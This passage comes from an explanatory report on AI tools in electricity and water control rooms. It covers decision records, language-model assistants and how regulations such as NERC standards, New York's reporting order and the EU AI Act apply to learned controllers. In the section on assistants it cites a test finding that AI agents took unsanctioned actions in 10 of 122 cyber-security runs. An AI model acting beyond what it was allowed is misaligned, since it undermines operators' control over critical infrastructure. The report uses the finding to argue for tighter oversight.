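| Approval | Operator accepts D at 14:09 because it costs nothing and a crew is working at F |
| Outcome | Coupler opens at 14:11; peak loading settles at 97%, not 94% |

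An engineer can use this record to investigate the gap between 94 and 97 per cent. The readings from substation D are older than the line trip, so they are an obvious possible cause. The engineer first runs policy 4.2 and the simulation on the stored inputs, which should reproduce the recommendation and the predicted 94 per cent. The engineer then replaces the old readings with correct ones and runs both again. If the simulation now predicts 97 per cent, the old readings caused the error. If the policy also switches to substation F, they changed the recommendation too. If neither result changes, the grid model is the most likely cause.

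The record also shows that the 14:06 check was not independent, because it used the same old readings as the policy. The operator's note about the crew explains a choice that nobody could have worked out from the electrical data. The record doesn't explain the policy's weights, but it contains most of what an investigator would need to know.

The inputs to each decision need little storage. A controller that decides every five minutes, using 5,000 eight-byte readings each time, produces about 4 gigabytes of inputs a year. Collecting the entries in one place takes more work, because SCADA, the vendor's software and the operator's log may each hold some of them and use slightly different clocks.

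Keeping the model version can be harder still. If the vendor runs the model on its own servers, the version that made a recommendation may no longer exist when the investigation starts. A utility can require the vendor to keep old versions and to announce new ones early enough for testing. Engineers could then run 500 stored cases through the old and new versions and examine any where the recommendations differ. The 500 cases should include plenty of outages.

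Ampyx Cyber recommends starting with an inventory of the utility's AI tools that records where they run, what data and systems they connect to, who uses them and how their output affects the work. Suppliers increasingly promise auditability. Khuhro lists it as a trait of systems like CAISO's, and LF Energy says an open-source assistant from AI4REALNET gives transparent, auditable recommendations by including explanations and uncertainty estimates. A buyer could test the promise by choosing one decision from last month and asking the supplier to reproduce it.

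### Language-model assistants

Assistants built on language models answer in ordinary sentences, so operators can question them easily, but the answers may still be hard to check. eGridGPT, from the US laboratory formerly called the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, is one of the better-known projects for control rooms. Choi and colleagues propose combining it with a digital twin, a simulated copy of the grid. They warn that models can hallucinate, producing false statements that look credible, and call for rigorous testing, validation and human oversight.

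By June 2026 the project had an alarm dashboard that ran an AI model on local computers. In *Control Room of the Future*, Choi (2026) describes the remaining hurdles. A language model produces probable answers, but a grid follows physical laws. Extreme events may be unlike anything in the model's training data, and confidentiality agreements keep grid data from developers. Choi also asks how AI fits with the NERC certification that human operators need.

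GridCompanion, a German assistant for control-room staff, has similar limits on its authority. According to VDE (2026), an association of electrical engineers, it helps staff with analysis but does not intervene in the grid, and it runs entirely on the grid operator's own computers.

Many newer designs leave the calculations to conventional software. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) describes assistants that turn plain-language requests into power-flow, OPF or contingency calculations. This greatly reduces the risk of invented numbers, but the language model still chooses what to calculate. Suppose an operator asks whether a line can come out of service this afternoon, and the assistant runs the calculation on this morning's demand. The conclusion can be wrong even if every number in the answer is correct. The paper argues that operators need to see the assumptions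 and calculation steps as well as the recommendation.

An assistant's explanation of its reasons can be fluent and wrong, because the model generates it in the same way as the answer. It is therefore no substitute for the list of calculations, with their inputs and results, which an operator can check against the real state of the grid.

The record for a language-model assistant must include the full question, any documents the model retrieved, each call to other software and the exact answer, since the same question may produce a different answer next time. Ampyx Cyber adds changes in access rights and outgoing messages to this list. It cites a report by the UK AI Security Institute in which AI agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 cyber-security test runs. Those agents were doing very different work from an alarm assistant, but the result is a good reason to give an assistant read-only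 access where that is enough.

An AI assistant that only summarizes alarms is still hard to supervise. If it reduces 300 alarms to five lines, an operator can check those lines in a minute or two but can't spot a missing alarm without going back to the full list. If the alarm feed has stopped, as it did in Ohio in 2003, the assistant may show few or no alarms, and operators could take this as a sign that all is well. A utility can rehearse both problems in a simulator by removing an important alarm from the summary or freezing the feed, then timing how long operators take to notice.

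## What regulators require

Transmission operators in North America must already by law have a monitor that alerts control-room staff when the alarm processor fails. This requirement, in force since 2018, comes from one of the two standards in NERC's *Proposed Reliability Standards IRO-018-1 and TOP-010-1*. FirstEnergy's operators got no such warning when their alarm processor failed in 2003. The requirement specifies a result, so it applies whether a utility processes its alarms with a language model or with software from the 1990s.

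Few binding rules for utilities mention AI. Most official documents that do mention it are guidance, which a utility can ignore without paying a fine.

| Rule or document | Who it binds | Names AI? | Applies from | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NERC reliability standards | Owners and operators of the bulk grid | No | 2007 in the US | Over $1.5 million per violation per day |
| US risk and resilience duty for water | Community systems serving over 3,300 people | No | 2018 | $25,000 a day, before inflation adjustment |
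| British energy and water licences | Licensed companies | No | Already in force | 10% of turnover |
| New York reporting order | Gas, water and electric utilities under state regulation | Yes | September 2026 | $100,000 a day, higher for some large utilities |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Suppliers and users of safety components | Yes | 2 December 2027 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
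| NERC white paper on AI | Nobody | Yes | 2024 | None |
| Ofgem guidance on AI | Nobody | Yes | May 2025 | None |
| Joint guidance on AI in operational technology | Nobody | Yes | December 2025 | None |

Actual penalties are usually far below these maximums. In 2019 a group of US utilities agreed to pay $10 million for 127 violations of NERC's cybersecurity standards, a record at the time.

### Duties that apply to any tool on the North American grid

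In the United States, NERC's standards become binding when the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. NERC, under FERC's oversight, or FERC itself can then enforce them, according to FERC's *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026). The standards cover the high-voltage bulk grid, while state regulators oversee most local distribution. A learned controller that reconnects a damaged feeder after a storm would therefore largely fall outside NERC's standards.

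NERC's standard TOP-001-6, *Transmission Operations*, requires each transmission operator to keep its area reliable, by acting itself or by instructing others. An operator that followed bad advice from software would still have that duty. Each operator must also ensure that a person or system completes a real-time assessment at least every 30 minutes, and must be able to prove it.

A Real-time Assessment covers present conditions and those that would follow a contingency. *Documenting Real-time Assessment Internal Controls* (2020), from ReliabilityFirst, a regional body that enforces the standards, describes it as a human assessment of the results from the state estimator and contingency analysis. NERC's definition doesn't include the word "human." A utility that let software complete the assessment alone would be taking a legal risk, though it is hard to tell how large.

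Utilities must still complete an assessment every 30 minutes when their tools fail. Guidance that NERC wrote for an earlier version of the standard gives examples of how to do this without contingency analysis, or after losing the entire energy management system. A utility that relies on a machine-learning system for advice would therefore need a method that works without it. However, 30 minutes is a long interval. In Ohio in 2003, the first two lines tripped 27 minutes apart, so a utility could have met today's rule without making an assessment between them.

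The standard with the alarm rule, TOP-010-1, also covers wrong data. It requires transmission operators to have a written procedure for judging the quality of their real-time data and their analysis, showing that quality to control-room staff, and dealing with problems. A state estimator can report that the data fit its model poorly, but a neural network usually produces an answer whatever data it receives. A detector of unfamiliar conditions could supply the missing quality signal, but the standard doesn't specify one or set an acceptable error rate.

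Two personnel standards cover the operators who receive advice from AI software. PER-003 requires utilities to staff real-time operating positions with NERC-certified operators. PER-005 requires a training programme and gives a utility six months to verify that its staff can perform a new or modified reliability task. Utilities show compliance with certificates and training records. The software needs no equivalent credential, so a utility can introduce it as long as a certified person makes the decisions.

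NERC's CIP cybersecurity standards concentrate on computers whose failure or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes. For the more important of these computers, CIP-010 requires the utility to record a baseline that includes software versions, custom programs and security patches. The utility must authorize each change to the baseline and update its records within 30 days.

Ampyx Cyber warns about unannounced model updates, which it thinks may never change this baseline. If the supplier hosts the model, the program on the utility's computer can keep the same version number while its recommendations change. The Hornsdale battery's firmware update would probably have been easier to catch, because it changed software on equipment at the site.

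Newer cybersecurity rules will take effect slowly. MRO (2026), another regional enforcement body, lists two final rules that FERC issued in March, one on virtualization (running several simulated computers on one machine) and one on basic protection for low-impact systems. *Standards Update* (Coyne, 2026) gives July 2028 as the enforcement date for many revised CIP standards, including those on change control and suppliers. The low-impact standard becomes enforceable in July 2029. A project on third-party cloud services, which matters most for models that suppliers host, had only reached the informal comment stage by August 2026.

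Other standards apply to the physical models that learned controllers train on. One standard in FERC's February order requires planning coordinators to compare their simulations with actual system behaviour at least every 24 months, both for steady power flows and for the grid's response to a local disturbance. The comparison could expose an error that a policy has learned from the simulator, if the policy's developers used the same model.

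Since 1 October 2026, NERC has also enforced a standard requiring large wind, solar and battery plants to stay connected through specified voltage and frequency disturbances. According to Coyne, owners must show that the plant's design meets the requirement, for example with simulations and protection settings. They must also keep measurements from real disturbances as they install recording equipment. If a software update made a plant disconnect too early, the design evidence could still indicate compliance, but the measurements would show the fault.

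### An approval process for automatic schemes

NERC's rules already require advance approval for one kind of automation, the remedial action scheme, which detects predefined conditions on the grid and responds automatically, for instance by tripping a generator, shedding load or opening lines. Under PRC-012-2, a scheme's owner must submit the design to the regional reliability coordinator and can't put the scheme into service until the coordinator approves it. The coordinator normally has four months to review the design. Coyne lists later duties, including a new evaluation within five years of approval and a functional test within six years, or twelve for schemes with limited impact.

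A closed-loop controller that tripped generators, as HADREC did in its PacifiCorp simulation, looks very much like such a scheme. It may not fit the definition's reference to "predetermined" conditions, however, because a learned policy responds to any combination of hundreds of readings rather than to conditions an engineer can list, as in a conventional scheme. Exempting the learned version on that basis would be odd, since the coordinator would have more reason to review it. The definition also excludes some routine automatic controls, including certain kinds of voltage regulation, so a controller like the Jiangsu prototype might not need approval under this rule.

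No binding NERC standard deals specifically with AI as a tool for operating the grid. NERC's 2024 white paper, which discusses human factors, is guidance. None of the projects Coyne lists as open for comment or ballot in August 2026 is about AI in control rooms. FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) requires NERC to file new standards by 31 December, but these concern large computing sites as electricity customers.

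### New York's reports on AI use

On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission voted to require utilities to report their AI use twice a year, so that it can find out what they are using before it decides what to restrict. Walton describes this as an audit of gas, water and electric utilities. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) says that utilities must explain how they use AI and state the type of model, such as classical machine learning or generative AI. The first reports were due in 60 days, which is 16 November if the period began with the vote.

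The commission's chairman, Rory Christian, said some of the work had already benefited New Yorkers but new tools bring risks. The stated concerns include privacy and made-up answers from AI models. National Grid, one of the larger utilities, said it would provide the requested inventory.

An inventory of AI tools is a sensible start, and it may uncover some that a utility's own engineers have forgotten. But the type of model is a poor guide to how dangerous a tool could be. Sorting by type would group a generative assistant that drafts customer letters with one that summarizes alarms, and a decision tree that forecasts demand with a neural network that opens switches. It would be more useful to ask whether each tool can act without approval, and what takes over if it stops.

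The order also leaves out much of the state's water supply, because the commission regulates private water companies but generally not municipal systems such as New York City's.

Montana's 2025 Right to Compute Act requires anyone who puts critical infrastructure under the control of an AI system to write a risk-management policy. The act covers operators that the New York order would not, but a written policy is weak evidence that a controller will handle a pump failure.

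### When the EU AI Act applies

The EU's AI Act is the most demanding of the rules that explicitly cover AI. Annex III, its list of high-risk uses, includes AI systems intended as safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the duties for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

A utility first has to decide whether its software counts as AI. The Act excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. The European Commission's non-binding 2025 guidelines also exclude some software that speeds up or approximates established optimization methods. The original GridOptions would probably fall outside the Act because it relies on brute-force calculation and shortest-path search. A neural network that imitates optimal power flow might too, even though its outputs can break the grid's limits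 by a wide margin. A load-shedding policy trained by trial and error would be much harder to exclude.

The next question is whether the system is a safety component, which the Act, as adopted in 2024, defines as a component that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. For critical infrastructure, an explanatory passage in the Act narrows this to systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function, such as systems that monitor water pressure. The passage excludes components meant only for cybersecurity.

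The definition of a safety component and the passage explaining it can conflict. A controller that runs every pump in a town is necessary for the supply to function, so the explanatory passage suggests that it is not a safety component. But its failure could leave a hospital without water, so it fits the definition. The definition carries more legal weight, but courts use explanatory passages to interpret it, so a utility can't be sure how a court would rule.

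If the system is high-risk, most duties fall on the provider, usually the company that developed it. The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, check that the training data are suitable, and design the system for human oversight, accuracy and robustness, including against faults. It must also build in automatic logging, write technical documentation and keep it for ten years. A utility that develops a controller for its own use takes on these duties.

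A utility that buys the system is a deployer. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it performs and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the utility suspects the system has become dangerous, it must stop using the system and tell the provider and the authorities.

For critical infrastructure, the provider assesses its own compliance, signs a declaration and registers the system with national authorities, without needing a regulator's prior approval. The provider must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning about it. The word "irreversible" could exclude many outages, because a utility usually restores the supply within hours or days.

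The Act also exempts systems in service before the start date unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A supplier therefore has some reason to sell a controller before December 2027 and then leave its design unchanged, even if a redesign would make it safer.

Other EU laws apply whether or not a utility uses AI. The regulation on system operation requires transmission operators to analyse contingencies and stay within security limits. Under the NIS2 cybersecurity directive, larger energy and water suppliers must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident and a fuller notification within 72 hours.

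### Guidance for Britain and for industrial control systems

Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, published guidance in May 2025 on the ethical use of AI. It recommends good practice in governance, risk management and staff competence to promote outcomes such as safety, security and fairness. The guidance adds no new duties, but Ofgem can still penalize a licensed company whose AI causes it to break an existing licence condition. A company that had ignored the guidance would find it harder to argue that it had taken reasonable care.

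The joint guidance of December 2025 deals more directly with the problems of a control room. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote it with its Australian counterpart and agencies from several other countries, including Britain, Canada and Germany. It covers operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The agencies advise owners to understand AI's particular risks, check that a use is justified before adopting it, set up governance and testing, and keep human oversight and a way to fail safely. They advise against using language models for safety decisions in these settings, and they prefer designs that send data out of the control network to the AI without giving it a lasting connection back.

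That last recommendation works well for a system that only gives advice, but it is awkward for a closed-loop controller, which has to send commands to the pumps. Permitting only a small, fixed set of commands, and checking each one separately, would preserve some of the protection.

### What water suppliers owe

Water suppliers have no international counterpart to NERC. They are responsible for water quality, for pressure in some places, and for having a plan for when something breaks. None of the main US or British duties mentions AI.

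In the United States, a 2018 amendment to the Safe Drinking Water Act requires community water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks and resilience and to prepare an emergency response plan. The assessment must cover electronic, computer and other automated systems, which easily includes a pump controller that uses machine learning. Every five years, each utility certifies to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that it has reviewed the assessment, but it does not submit the assessment. The EPA therefore can't learn from the certificate whether a utility uses an AI controller or how that controller behaves without power.

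In March 2023 EPA told states to include cybersecurity in their routine inspections of water systems. Several states and two water associations challenged the instruction in court, and EPA withdrew it in October.

States certify the people who operate water systems, and many also require a pressure of at least 20 psi throughout the network. In tests on the Net3 network, the controller with language-model forecasts left pressure below 20 psi in about 15 per cent of cases. A utility with those results would have breached that requirement, however much energy it saved.

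In England and Wales, the Water Industry Act 1991 requires companies to maintain an efficient and economical supply system and to deliver wholesome water at adequate pressure. Companies must generally pay customers if pressure falls below a head of 7 m on two occasions within 28 days, each lasting at least an hour. English companies must also plan for emergencies in which the pipes fail, and be able to provide each person with at least 10 litres of water a day by other means. Larger suppliers have cybersecurity duties under regulations from 2018 and can be fined up to £17 million for breaching them.

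These duties give a company a reason to keep its tanks reasonably full. But the pressure payment is due only once customers have had a poor supply, and it may be too small to make the company change a pumping schedule that saves money every night.

### The rules applied to a pump controller

Suppose a town of 60,000 people lets a learned controller start and stop its pumps in a closed loop. A separate float switch starts a pump if the water in the tank gets too low.

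In the United States, no rule prevents the town from switching the controller on immediately, as long as the water stays safe, the pressure meets state requirements and a certified operator is in charge. The town should include the controller in its next risk assessment. Systems of this size had to certify their last assessment by the end of 2025 and must certify the next by the end of 2030, so a controller that entered service in early 2027 could run for almost four years before the town had to certify an assessment that covered it. If the town were in New York and owned its water system, the state's new reports wouldn't cover the controller either.

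In England, a water supplier that used an AI controller would owe customers the same water pressure and quality as before. It would need records from its pressure sensors, and its emergency plan should still work if the controller fails.

In the EU, the town would have to settle whether the controller is a safety component. The float switch helps the town argue that it isn't, because the switch keeps water in the tank if the controller stops, so the controller's failure is less likely to endanger anyone. The switch itself performs the safety function, but it isn't AI. The definition of a safety component is uncertain, but it at least gives towns a reason to install an independent fallback, since without one they would find it harder to argue that the high-risk duties don't apply.

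### The rules applied to a switching adviser

Suppose a US transmission operator buys software that recommends a topology action every five minutes, and a certified operator approves or rejects each one.

The utility would need a real-time assessment at least every 30 minutes, so the adviser could make six recommendations between assessments. A careful utility would still run contingency analysis before each switching action. Its evidence of compliance would include the assessment logs, its procedure for handling bad data, training records for the new task and, if the adviser falls under CIP-010, a record of software changes. The cybersecurity standards may well apply in full if operators rely on the adviser in emergencies, because misleading advice could then harm the grid within 15 minutes.

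If the AI adviser caused an overload, any NERC penalty would fall on the utility. NERC has no direct power over the supplier, so the utility would have to protect itself through its contract, for instance by requiring notice of each model update. By contrast, the EU's AI Act places most duties for high-risk systems on the supplier.

A European supplier might argue that its advisory system isn't high-risk, because it only prepares a decision that a person makes. The Act exempts some preparatory tasks if they pose no significant risk, but the supplier would have to document its reasoning. The argument is fairly good for plans that operators study the evening before, but weaker for advice during an emergency, when an operator may have a minute or two to approve it.

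If the US utility later removed the approval step, the adviser might become a remedial action scheme even if its software stayed the same, and the reliability coordinator would then have to approve it in advance.

### Whether AI should need its own approval

Nearly all of these rules leave the utility or its supplier to judge whether a learned controller is good enough. A regulator could instead require approval before any such controller goes into service.

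The best argument for requiring approval before use is that rules penalizing bad outcomes work poorly when those outcomes are rare. A controller that fails in one emergency out of ten can easily run for several years without facing one it can't handle, leaving the utility with a perfect record. Fining the utility after a failure doesn't restore the supply. Small water utilities also lack the staff to test a neural network, whereas a single approving body could hire specialists and examine each product once for all of them.

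That body could also collect evidence that no single utility has. Suppose 200 water systems use the same controller and each has one serious pump failure a year. If the controller handles all 200 failures in the first year, the 95 per cent upper bound on the share it would mishandle is about 1.5 per cent. One utility would need 200 years to collect the same evidence. The networks differ, and the shared software makes the results less independent, so the real bound would be higher. Pooled reports could also reveal a shared fault before it affected many utilities at once.

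Past failures weaken the case for requiring approval only for AI. Such a rule would not have covered the alarm software in Ohio, the Hornsdale battery's setting, or the relays and manual reactors in Iberia. It would also give suppliers a reason to call their products optimization rather than AI, which is easy because many of them combine a learned forecast with an ordinary solver.

Under the rules for remedial action schemes, an owner needs new approval after changing a scheme's logic, except to correct errors. If each retraining counted as a change, a controller retrained monthly could never get through a four-month review. Developers might then leave an outdated policy in service, which could be worse than using a new, unapproved one.

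It would make more sense to base approval on what the software can do without a person, whether or not it uses machine learning. Software that only forecasts or advises would need little beyond the existing duties, though advice that operators have almost no time to check would need more scrutiny. A controller that sheds load, trips generators or runs a town's only pumps would need approval even if an engineer had written every rule. Reviewers could approve the range of permitted commands, the safety filter and the fallback, and let developers retrain the policy within those limits. They would have to review the system again only if someone wanted to widen the range, or if an equipment change might stop the filter or the fallback from working.
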